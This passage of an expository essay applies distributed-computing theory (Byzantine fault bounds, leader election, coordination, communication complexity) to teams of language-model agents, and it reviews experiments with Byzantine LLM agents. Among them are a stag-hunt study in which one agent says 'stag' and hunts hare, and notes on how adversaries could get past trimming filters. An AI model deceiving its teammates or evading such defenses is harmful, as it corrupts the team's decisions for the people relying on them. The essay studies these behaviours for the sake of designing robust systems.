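But C₀ has decided 0 and A₁ has decided 1, so the protocol can't exist.

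Random choice got agents around the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, but not around this one. If the programs flip coins, at least one of the three pairs still breaks its requirement in every run of the ring, so the three probabilities of failure add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/3. The bound therefore applies to the seven coding agents whether or not the operator leaves the random draw on. The Byzantine agent only has to run the other agents' programs, which is easy for a copy of the same model.

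### From three agents to seven

The general bound follows from the three-agent case by grouping. If a protocol let 3f agents tolerate f Byzantine ones, three larger agents could each run f of the programs. One Byzantine larger agent would corrupt only f programs, which the protocol could tolerate. Three agents could then tolerate one Byzantine agent, which is impossible, so consensus requires n ≥ 3f + 1. Seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine agents, but tolerating three requires ten.

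Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of generals needed. Suppose honest lieutenants only had to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time ordered by an honest commander. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who chose a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who chose 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant who chose a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two honest lieutenants could never make opposite decisions, so a solution to the easier problem would also solve the original one for three generals.

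Lamport and colleagues also gave an algorithm that works whenever n ≥ 3f + 1. With four agents and one fault, the commander sends its value to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If a lieutenant is Byzantine, each honest lieutenant holds at least two true copies of the commander's value, which form a majority. If the commander is Byzantine, all three lieutenants are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result.

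To tolerate more faults, lieutenants also relay the messages that other lieutenants relayed to them. With seven agents and two faults, the commander sends 6 messages, the lieutenants send 30 to relay those, and then another 120 to relay the 30. Sharing one agent's value therefore takes 156 messages, and sharing all seven agents' values takes 1,092. An ordinary program can send that many in moments, which is another reason not to have the models run the protocol.

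### Rounds and connections

This algorithm takes f + 1 rounds, as many as the protocol for crashes. No deterministic algorithm can always finish sooner, because a Byzantine agent may crash, so the lower bound for crashes also applies here. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog on distributed computing, proves that bound with an adversary that crashes one agent per round. Suppose agent j crashes while sending its messages, and the team's outcome depends on whether j's message reached agent i. The adversary then crashes i at the start of the next round, before i can tell anyone. The others can't tell whether i received the message, so the outcome wasn't settled. The adversary repeats this to keep the team undecided until it runs out of crashes.

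Seven agents must allow for three rounds to tolerate two faults. They need two rounds even when nothing goes wrong, because a protocol designed for up to f crashes needs at least min(k + 2, f + 1) rounds when k agents crash. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) notes that the possibility of a failure is enough to make the protocol run longer. Random choices can reduce the expected number of rounds to a constant, though some runs may still take f + 1 rounds.

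The network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it in two, must also be at least 2f + 1. For two faults, that means at least five. If only 2f agents carry all the traffic between two parts of the team, f of them could relay a 0 while the other f claim it was a 1, and the agents on the far side couldn't tell which half to believe.

The shared queue links every pair of agents directly, which counts as a connectivity of six. Many operators instead route all messages through a lead agent, which reduces the connectivity to one. A single Byzantine lead agent can then cause the workers to reach different decisions, however many workers there are.

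### Signatures and public statements

In the ring proof, a Byzantine B sits between C₀ and A₁ and has to pass on messages as if they came from the honest C and A, who never sent them. If agents sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, B can't do this, and the proof fails.

Lamport and colleagues gave an algorithm for signed messages. The commander signs its order, and each lieutenant adds its own signature and passes the order on. If the commander signed both "passed" and "failed", every honest lieutenant eventually sees both and uses the same default. The algorithm works with any number of Byzantine agents. It also works on less connected networks, as long as the honest agents are connected to one another through honest agents.

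Even with signatures, consensus requires an honest majority. If three of six agents start with 0 and three start with 1, either half could be Byzantine, and the honest half must decide on the value it started with. The requirement is therefore n ≥ 2f + 1, so seven agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones.

A channel on which everyone sees the same statements has the same effect in a synchronous system. All honest agents see the same seven votes, count them in the same way and get the same majority. It is tempting to conclude that preventing equivocation is always enough. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012), proved that it isn't when messages can be delayed without limit. They divide 3f agents into three groups, one of which contains the sender, and consider each protection alone:

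- *Agents can't equivocate but have no signatures.* The middle group falsely tells the last group what the sender said. It tells everyone the same story, so it never contradicts itself. Messages from the sender's group arrive too late to expose the lie.
- *Agents have signatures but can equivocate.* The sender's group tells the other two groups different things. The signatures would prove this as soon as the two compared notes, but their messages to each other arrive only after both have decided.

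With both protections, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine agents, without adding agents or messages, though the messages become much longer. The table shows the resulting limits. In the asynchronous rows, agents also need random choice or one of the other ways around the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson.

| Timing | Protection | Agents needed for consensus | Byzantine agents that seven can tolerate |
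|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | None | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Synchronous | Signatures, or a channel that prevents equivocation | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Asynchronous | None, or only one of the two | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Asynchronous | Both | 2f + 1 | 3 |

Coding agents can easily give everyone the same report and prove who wrote it. An agent does the first by committing its test report to the repository. Git doesn't verify the author name on a commit, so the operator should give each agent its own signing key and keep the keys in separate sandboxes. Before they start, the agents also need a trusted list of who owns which key, which the operator can put in the common prompt. Rambaud stresses the need for such a list in work on message authentication.

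Signatures don't need to be strong if nobody is attacking the system. Against random malfunction, a signature only has to be unlikely to arise by accident. Lamport complains in a later note on the 1980 paper that most readers missed this, and designers rule signatures out as too expensive and use 3f + 1 processors instead. Language models add a difficulty because they tend to summarize. A signature covers exact text and can't protect a paraphrase, so the software around the model should forward the original report.

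### Is a misread prompt a Byzantine fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a language-model agent that hallucinates is Byzantine. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, count it as honest, provided its errors are within what is expected of such a model. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count it as Byzantine, but distinguish "faulty" agents, which follow the protocol and get things wrong, from "adversarial" agents, which may do anything.

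Whether a mistaken agent counts as faulty depends on what it got wrong. Suppose the user asks for dates "in the usual format", and one agent takes this to mean the American one. It votes for that format, tells everyone the same thing and accepts the result. For the purpose of consensus, it is an honest agent with an unusual input. The one-third bound doesn't prevent agreement even if three of the seven agents misread the prompt this way. But an agent that misreads the voting rule, or reports different things to different colleagues because its context changed in between, has departed from the protocol and counts as faulty under the theorem, whatever the reason.

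An operator can safely treat every mistaken agent as Byzantine, because a protocol that tolerates two Byzantine agents also tolerates any two mistaken ones. But the impossibility result for Byzantine agents doesn't necessarily apply to agents that are only mistaken. Its proof relies on an agent that imitates several others consistently, which a confused agent rarely does.

Misreading can, however, make the decision worse. Lamport and colleagues say that their algorithms can make all processors use the same input, but can't make a faulty input device give a meaningful one. They suggest having several devices and taking a vote. Voting on the processors' results assumes that non-faulty processors with the same input produce the same output, which is true of flight computers but not of coding agents. Seven agents asked for the same function may write seven different correct versions, so they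 would have to vote on something they can compare, such as the result of a test.

### Errors that come together

Voting also works much better if the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of the seven agents misreads a prompt with probability 0.1. If they err independently, the chance that three or more do so is

1 − (0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 per cent. If they always err together, it is 10 per cent. For a simple majority vote, which fails when four or more are wrong, the difference is between 0.27 per cent and 10 per cent.

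Even partial dependence between agents' errors makes it more likely that several agents err together. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts mislead every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently, just often enough to bring its overall error rate to 10 per cent. Three or more agents then err in about 5.4 per cent of cases, and in nearly all of these the whole team is wrong. Adding more agents would hardly change this.

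Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent, even when the models come from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting because picking the best model requires knowing which one it is. But a majority vote of 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors would have outscored every individual model.

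*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster, human or model, wrong in the same direction, but this doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

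The seven coding agents are probably worse off than these mixed groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The seven agents are copies of one model, so they differ only in their contexts and random draws. Replacing a few with another developer's model would help somewhat. An outside check such as a test suite should help more, unless its author misread the prompt in the same way.

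### What happened when language models tried to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave language models a very simple consensus task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no preference for which number is chosen. In each round, every agent sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

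The first 600 games had no adversary and used groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Only 41.6 per cent ended in valid consensus, and most failures were timeouts. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 4 reached valid consensus 46.6 per cent of the time and groups of 16 did so 33.3 per cent of the time. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and roughly doubled the time it took to reach agreement.

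These groups are synchronous and honest, so no theorem prevents them from agreeing. The rule "everyone adopts the smallest starting number" would succeed every time in one round. The failures come from the models and prompts.

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents beside eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, with 25 games for each number of adversaries. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate, mainly by keeping the group from finishing. The adversaries almost never caused an invalid consensus. The stopping rule made it easier for them to prolong the game. With three or four adversaries, stopping takes eight votes, so if the adversaries withhold theirs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

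These results do not test the one-third bound, because its proof depends on equivocation, where an agent sends different messages to different recipients, and the simulator made every Byzantine agent send the same message to everyone. Without equivocation, and with synchronous rounds, eight honest agents could in theory agree despite four or even seven adversaries. However, the validity rule is harder to satisfy than the bound suggests. If all the starting numbers differ and an adversary behaves exactly like an honest agent with its own number, no decision rule can guarantee that the honest agents will avoid choosing that number.

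Anand and Pappas repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a repair. They used fifteen honest agents and a growing number of adversaries, some of which pushed the numbers up while others pushed them down. The bound permits agreement with up to seven adversaries, which would make 22 agents in total (3 × 7 + 1), but the honest agents often failed to agree when there were far fewer. In one set of ten games per setting, they agreed in seven games with no adversaries, one game with two adversaries and three games with four. Longer games didn't reliably improve the rate of agreement.

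Anand and Pappas fixed the problem with a trimming filter taken from 1980s work on approximate agreement. Before an agent sees the proposals, ordinary code sorts them and removes the f lowest and the f highest. If at most f agents are Byzantine, the remaining proposals all lie within the range of the honest ones. For instance, a Byzantine number above all the honest ones must be among the f highest, so the filter removes it. With seven agents and f = 2, the middle three proposals remain.

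Trimming brought agreement to nearly 100 per cent. It was the safeguard that kept working beyond its proven limit, because these adversaries proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. The operator needn't know how many adversaries there are. With the filter set for six and only zero, two or four present, every game ended in agreement, while unfiltered groups agreed in 60, 30 and 20 per cent of games respectively. The filter helped even without an adversary, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from giving confused models fewer numbers to process.

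Trimming requires values that can be ordered. The coding agents could use it to agree on a timeout or a cost estimate, but not on a database design, because designs have no highest or lowest value to discard.

### Stronger models and questions with a right answer

Lee and colleagues adapted trimming to text. Each agent scores the other agents' answers, discards up to F of those it rates below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. They tested this on problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament with four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than those in the number games. The honest agents' answers were all correct at the start, and 93 per cent were correct after six rounds.

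This test does not contradict the one-third bound, even though three of the seven agents were adversaries, which is more than the bound allows. The bound applies to values that an agent can learn only from others, whereas an honest agent can check a proposed solution to a mathematics problem on its own. Other agents' lies hurt it only if it believes them. The honest agents in this test would have done better working alone, since they lost seven points by communicating and had nothing to gain from it.

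The same experiment also tested a rival method, which gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. When the adversaries reported full confidence, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100 to 10 per cent. The method comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports that language-model teams can withstand six malicious agents out of seven, far more than the classical bound allows.

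Zheng and colleagues' own figures are a reason for some caution. In the first grade-school mathematics test, between 63 and 71 per cent of all agents had the right answer before any discussion. If the six malicious agents had all answered wrongly, the figure could not have exceeded 14 per cent, so most of them answered correctly. They seem to have been weaker models answering ten selected questions as well as they could. In a later test all six were wrong, and a fully connected team still recovered the correct answer every time. But in that test Zheng and colleagues measured confidence from the models' internal activations. This works if a trusted party can inspect every agent and the agents can't falsify the reading, which is a large addition to the classical conditions.

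An agent can lie about what it will do, and no calculation can check such a lie in advance. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Each player first broadcast one word, then chose to hunt stag or hare. If all four chose stag, each earned 10. Otherwise, choosing hare earned 3 and choosing stag earned nothing. One Byzantine player always said "stag" and hunted hare. This alone prevented the group from earning 10 each, so the interesting question is how the others responded.

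The models chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second. Their written reasoning shows that they had noticed the deception, yet they still chose stag half the time over the whole game, for no reward. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently, while Qwen and Llama usually kept cooperating and earned about a fifth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, switched in all 17 of its games in one line-up but in only 8 of 14 in a larger one. Detecting a liar is evidently easier for these models than deciding how to respond. A protocol can set the response for them, for example by requiring them to ignore any agent whose signed statements contradict each other.

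### Adversaries during training

Byzantine faults can also occur while a model is learning. In distributed training, each machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, a vector used to adjust the model, and the machines use the average of these gradients. One Byzantine machine can set that average to any vector. If six honest machines send gradients that add up to S, the seventh can make the average equal u by sending 7u − S.

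Robust training replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. Jo and Park compare three such rules that they considered for combining agents' scores. By their formulas, the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, tolerates three Byzantine vectors out of seven. Krum, which picks a vector close to many others, tolerates two, and Bulyan, a stricter combination of selection and trimming, tolerates one. These figures assume that whoever applies the rule is honest and receives all the vectors.

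El-Mhamdi and colleagues removed that assumption in a 2021 paper on collaborative learning. Their machines have no trusted server, hold different data and communicate asynchronously. The paper proves that learning under these conditions is equivalent to a problem called averaging agreement, in which each machine starts with a vector and the honest machines must end up with nearly identical vectors close to the average of their starting vectors. The permitted error is a constant times the largest distance between any two of those starting vectors.

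Machines that can solve averaging agreement can learn together by using it to combine their gradients at every training step. Conversely, machines that can learn together can solve averaging agreement. If each machine's task is to minimize the squared distance to its own starting vector, the model that minimizes the total over the honest machines is the average of their vectors, so they solve averaging agreement by learning it. A limit on either problem is therefore a limit on the other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave one algorithm that needs n ≥ 3f + 1, the best possible, and another that needs n ≥ 6f + 1 but stays closer to the true average. Seven machines can tolerate two Byzantine ones with the first algorithm and one with the second.

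Differences between the honest machines' data limit accuracy, and no algorithm can remove this limit. Suppose five of seven machines start with 0, two start with 1, and up to two may be Byzantine. If the two with 1 are Byzantine, the honest machines all started with 0, so no error is permitted and they must answer 0. If instead two of the machines with 0 are Byzantine, the two with 1 are honest and the honest average is 2/5. The three machines that are honest in both cases see the same messages in both, so they also answer 0 in the second case, which is off by 2/5. In general, with n machines of which up to f are Byzantine, the error is f/(n − f) times the gap between the two kinds of data. More training doesn't reduce this error, but it disappears if all honest machines have the same data.

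Later work made this limit more exact for training with a trusted server. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2022 that the unavoidable error grows with both the share of Byzantine machines and the variation among honest gradients. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues found that this variation also lowers the number of Byzantine machines that training can survive. If the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average can be as large as G² plus B² times the squared length of that average, the fraction of Byzantine machines must be below 1/(2 + B²). This bound is the familiar one-half when B = 0 and one-quarter when B² = 2, so training with seven machines can survive at most three Byzantine machines in the first case and one in the second.

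These limits don't apply to the seven coding agents while their weights stay fixed. They would start to matter if the operator updated the model on what each agent learned from its own work, because an agent with an unusual job might then look the same as one with corrupted logs. Corruption in the original training is harder to contain because all seven agents would have the same fault, and no vote among them could reveal it.

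## Identical agents and agents that see only their neighbours

Seven honest agents whose messages arrive on time can still get stuck because they are too alike. If they see the same seven open tasks and reason the same way, they may all start on the same one.

### Why identical agents cannot choose a leader

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic agents without identifiers cannot choose a leader in a symmetric network. Choosing a leader means that exactly one agent declares itself the leader and all the others declare that they are not.

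The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove by induction that identical agents in a ring, working in synchronous rounds, can't elect a single leader. All agents start in the same state. If they are in the same state before a round, they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages, do the same computation and end the round in the same state. If one agent ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round. This is true even if the agents know the size of the ring.

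Irregular timing doesn't reliably help either. Fokkink shows in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* that no algorithm that always finishes can elect a leader among identical agents in an asynchronous network. In outline, the scheduler can let each agent take the same step in turn, leaving them all in the same state again.

Whether identical agents can elect a leader depends on the shape of their network. In a star, the agent in the middle has more neighbours than the others, so it can declare itself leader. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Angluin described the networks where electing a leader can't be guaranteed, using an idea from topology called a covering. One network covers a smaller one if every agent in it has the same surroundings as a counterpart in the smaller one. For example, the ring of six programs in the proof about Byzantine agents covers an ordinary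 team of three. Two agents with the same counterpart can stay in the same state forever, so no deterministic algorithm can be sure to single out one of them.

Distinct identifiers, different inputs or independent random choices can break the symmetry. If the agents have distinct identifiers, they can exchange them and make the agent with the lowest one the leader. Inputs work the same way if one agent's input differs from all the others. To use random choices, each of the seven agents can, for example, draw a number from one to a million and send it to the rest, and the agent with the highest number becomes the leader. There are 21 pairs of agents, so the chance that any two draw the same number is at most 21 in a million, and if the highest number is tied, they draw again. As in randomized consensus, they finish with probability one, but there is no fixed limit on how long they take.

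### Copies of one language model

Angluin's conditions hold exactly for copies of a language model that have the same weights, identical contexts and deterministic output. Giving each copy its own name in the prompt, such as "You are agent 3", breaks these conditions because the contexts differ. The seven coding agents write to the queue under their own names, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they still need a rule that uses the names.

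A test in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to take eight targets. At each step, both picked a target simultaneously, without communicating. In one version a target counted only if exactly one copy picked it, so they had to differ, and in another it counted only if both picked it, so they had to match. The prompt told them to work out a division of labour and take the part for their role. The table gives the share of 150 episodes in which they took all eight targets. Temperature sets how random the model's output is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word.

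| What distinguishes the copies | Must match, temperature 0 | Must differ, temperature 0 | Must differ, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 100% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

Without labels, two copies did far worse than one agent working alone, which would need only eight steps. The copies didn't behave identically, since they collided or otherwise gained nothing in about 80 per cent of steps, and perfect copies would have collided at every step. Temperature 0 probably didn't make the output fully deterministic, because small rounding differences on a server can change a close choice.

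With a plainer prompt and at temperature 0, copies labelled Leader and Follower completed no episodes in the version Yuan and colleagues examined most closely, because an agent could not tell from its label which targets were its own. The operator of the seven coding agents can avoid this by numbering the agents and the tasks and telling each agent to take the task with its own number.

### When shared habits help and when they hurt

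If the seven agents instead pick tasks independently and uniformly at random, without communicating, there are 7⁷ equally likely outcomes. Their choices all differ in 7! of these, so the probability of a perfect division is

7!/7⁷ = 5,040/823,543 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. On average, between two and three of the seven tasks go untouched.

Yuan and colleagues prove that agents drawing independently from the same probabilities can't do better than this. With two agents, the chance that both pick task k is the square of its probability, and the sum of these squares is smallest when all tasks are equally likely. Copies of a language model usually pick some tasks more often than others, which makes a division less likely and a match more likely. The table shows this for seven agents that are all more likely to pick one particular task and equally likely to pick any of the other six.

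| Probability of picking the favourite | All seven differ | All seven match |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (no real favourite) | 0.6% | 0.0008% |
| 1/2 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | about 1 in 600 million | 70% |

Copies can beat 0.6 per cent only if something distinguishes them. Their shared habits then help, because all of them are likely to think of the same way to divide the work.

In practice, identical copies can coordinate far less well than agents that choose uniformly at random. In the test with eight targets, two agents that picked uniformly among the remaining targets would have finished in time in about 98 per cent of episodes, whereas unlabelled copies at temperature 1 did so in 11.3 per cent. Raising the temperature makes the draws more varied but doesn't make them uniform. An agent that needs a fair random choice should therefore call a random number generator.

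*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games against copies of themselves, telling them that the other player ran the same model. It scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with zero set at the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently, but above zero when they had to match. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in both kinds of game.

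Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a player number that could break the tie, but they report querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models saw those labels, the two stronger models may have been better at using them.

Memory of earlier rounds can also help agents escape a deadlock. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a ring of 3, 5 or 11, where each chooses between two colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. An odd ring always leaves at least one clash. If all the agents start with the same colour and each switches to avoid its neighbours, they all switch together and keep clashing. OpenAI's o3 escaped by keeping notes and adopting rules such as waiting a turn before switching. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini stayed stuck. They had node numbers and random sampling, so Angluin's theorem doesn't explain their failure. A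 simple program in which each agent reconsidered its colour with probability 0.3 at each step came closer to the optimum than o3 on every ring. In a small follow-up test, GPT-5.1 generated a rule that the agent with the smallest node number switches.

### Conventions that a new partner does not share

Agents that train together can develop private conventions. Any signal works if both agents learn it, but a partner from another training run may have learned the opposite meaning. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues framed this problem as zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents must work together at their first meeting, with no earlier messages and no further training. Their designers may agree on a general learning rule but not on a strategy for the particular game.

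A small game used by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, shows the difficulty. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. She can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to remove the wall. Bob earns the pair 10 if he names the animal correctly and costs them 10 if he gets it wrong. (Either player can also give up for a small reward.)

Swapping the conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" leaves the game unchanged, so the rules favour neither. A pair that trained together can earn 10 every time. If Alice and Bob trained separately and each learned one of the two conventions at random, they gain 10 half the time and lose 10 the other half, for an average of 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so it is the better choice with a new partner.

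Hu and colleagues proposed a learning rule called other-play, which randomly swaps interchangeable labels during training. An arbitrary signal then brings no reward on average, so the agents learn to remove the wall. A later method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had acted at random.

Language models have conventions of this kind without having trained on the game. Hayler and colleagues report an episode in which Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each called its choice the usual or natural one. Models that wrote programs for the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

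Stronger models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse, even though a copy should find the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases, but once told this it did so in only about 5 per cent. In the other cases it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal.

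A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently. But the same instruction can do harm where a convention would work. When Yuan and colleagues gave it to copies that had to match, the copies succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.7 per cent under an ordinary reasoning prompt.

For the coding team, this partly offsets the advantage of mixing models from different developers. The models' errors are less alike, but they may disagree about whether "done" means the code is written or has passed its tests. The operator should define such words in the common prompt.

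### How far information travels

In a large team, an agent may hear only from a few neighbours. After t rounds, it can know only what agents within t links of it knew at the start. The network's diameter, D, is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart.

Seven agents in a line have D = 6. If they may release the software only when all seven are ready, the first agent needs six rounds to hear from the last. Agreeing on a value takes less time, because everyone can adopt the middle agent's proposal after three rounds. Two rounds are not enough if agents that all start with the same value must keep it. Suppose the first four start with 0 and the last three with 1. After two rounds, the first agent has heard only 0s and the last only 1s, so the first must choose 0 and the last must choose 1. Both tasks take a number of rounds proportional to D.

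Other tasks need only local information. In colouring, each agent must pick a colour that none of its neighbours has. Identical deterministic agents in a ring can't do this, because agents in the same state pick the same colour. Agents with distinct identifiers can do it quickly with three colours. Nathan Linial proved in 1992 that this takes Ω(log* n) rounds for n agents, and an earlier algorithm by Cole and Vishkin matches this bound up to a constant factor. The function log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. It is 3 for seven agents, 4 for a hundred, and at most 5 for any team that could exist.

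A simplified proof treats the algorithm as a rule that assigns colours to windows of identifiers. After t rounds, an agent knows the identifiers of 2t + 1 consecutive agents, itself in the middle, and its colour depends only on these. Consider stretches of the ring where the identifiers increase:

1. Take a rule that uses k colours. To make a rule for windows one identifier shorter, label each shorter window with the set of colours the old rule could give it once the next identifier is added.
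2. Neighbouring windows still get different labels. The old rule's colour for the two windows combined belongs to the first set. If it also belonged to the second, the old rule could give two neighbours the same colour.
3. There are at most 2ᵏ such sets. Shortening the window repeatedly therefore turns 3 colours into at most 8, then 256, then 2²⁵⁶ labels, and so on.
4. Once the window holds a single identifier, every identifier needs its own label, because any two agents could be neighbours.

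After one round, each agent sees a window of three identifiers. The proof shortens this window twice, which shows that one round can't be enough for more than 256 agents. It rules out two rounds only when the number of agents exceeds 2 to the power 2²⁵⁶.

If only two colours are available in a ring with an even number of agents, one agent's colour determines all the others. Agents on opposite sides must therefore coordinate, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the ring.

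### AgentsNet and later tests

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) turned five standard problems into tests for language models. Each agent had a unique name and could write only to its neighbours. The main test covered ten models and 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Agents had 2D + 1 rounds for leader election and consensus, and four to six rounds for the other tasks. A team scored only if its whole solution was correct. The table shows bounds on the number of rounds, and scores as the percentage of correct solutions.

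| Task | What the agents must do | Lower bound | Range across models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Join a different group from every neighbour | Ω(log* n) | 5–62 | 62 |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end and none is superfluous | Ω(log* n) | 7–73 | 73 |
| Matching | Form pairs of neighbours until no more are possible | Ω(log* n) | 12–75 | 75 |
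| Leader election | Choose exactly one leader | Ω(D) | 19–100 | 89 |
| Consensus | All give the same answer, 0 or 1 | Ω(D) | 67–100 | 99 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 80 per cent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70. The models did worst on the tasks with the lowest bounds, so a shortage of rounds doesn't explain the pattern. In the three local tasks, many neighbours must settle on different roles at once. Consensus only requires the agents to give the same answer, and it was easier than usual here because they had no starting values to respect. If every agent always answered 1, they would succeed without sending any messages, so the Ω(D) bound doesn't really apply to this version.

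Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of up to 100 agents, where its scores fell almost to zero, partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If each of 100 agents independently goes wrong 3 per cent of the time, the team succeeds only about 5 per cent of the time. Transcripts from the main test also show agents settling on a strategy too late, or following one without telling their neighbours. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

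Later work confirms that the local tasks are feasible. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, ran an ordinary program on networks of 16 agents. With the same number of rounds as the language models, it solved every local problem. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash pseudocode for parts of the algorithm reduced its colouring errors from typically two or three clashing links to fewer than one. The full pseudocode helped less with colouring, and it made matching results worse than they were with no guidance.

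The shape of the network also affects the results. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, repeated the tests with 4 to 100 agents in several kinds of network. Only fully connected teams reached consensus consistently. With 100 agents, they took 3 rounds and 2.6 million tokens, compared with 19 rounds and 18 million tokens in a network where agents talked only to nearby agents. However, fully connected teams of 50 scored only 0.24 on matching, compared with 0.68 in a network built around a few hubs, possibly because the fully connected teams had 3 rounds instead of 11 to sort out competing offers.

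The queue links every pair of the seven coding agents, so its width is one and the locality bounds hardly restrict them. If the operator arranges the agents in a line, where each reports only to the next, the width rises to six. But when every pair is linked, each agent may have to read six messages in every round.

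## How much agents must tell each other when information is divided

Linking every pair of agents shortens the distance information has to travel, but it doesn't reduce how much they have to send when each holds a different part of what the team needs to know. Andrew Yao began the study of this amount, called communication complexity, in 1979.

### Two agents with separate inputs

Yao's model has two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice holds an input x, Bob holds an input y, and neither can see the other's. Both know a function f and want to compute f(x, y). They agree beforehand on a protocol that determines who sends each bit and how that bit depends on the sender's input and the bits sent so far. The communication complexity of f is the smallest number of bits that is enough for some protocol to compute f correctly on every pair of inputs.

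Messages arrive at once and unaltered, and computation is free, as in the standard models of distributed computing.

If each input has n bits and f has a yes-or-no answer, n + 1 bits of communication are always enough, because Alice can send her whole input and Bob can work out the answer and send it back.

### Comparing two files

Suppose two agents each have a copy of a file with n bits and must find out whether the copies are identical. A deterministic protocol can't do this with fewer than n + 1 bits. The proof uses a fooling set, a collection of input pairs that have the same correct answer but can't lead to the same conversation. Here it contains the 2ⁿ pairs (x, x) in which both agents have the same file. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) give the argument:

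1. Suppose a correct protocol led to the same conversation on (x, x) and on (y, y), for two different files x and y.
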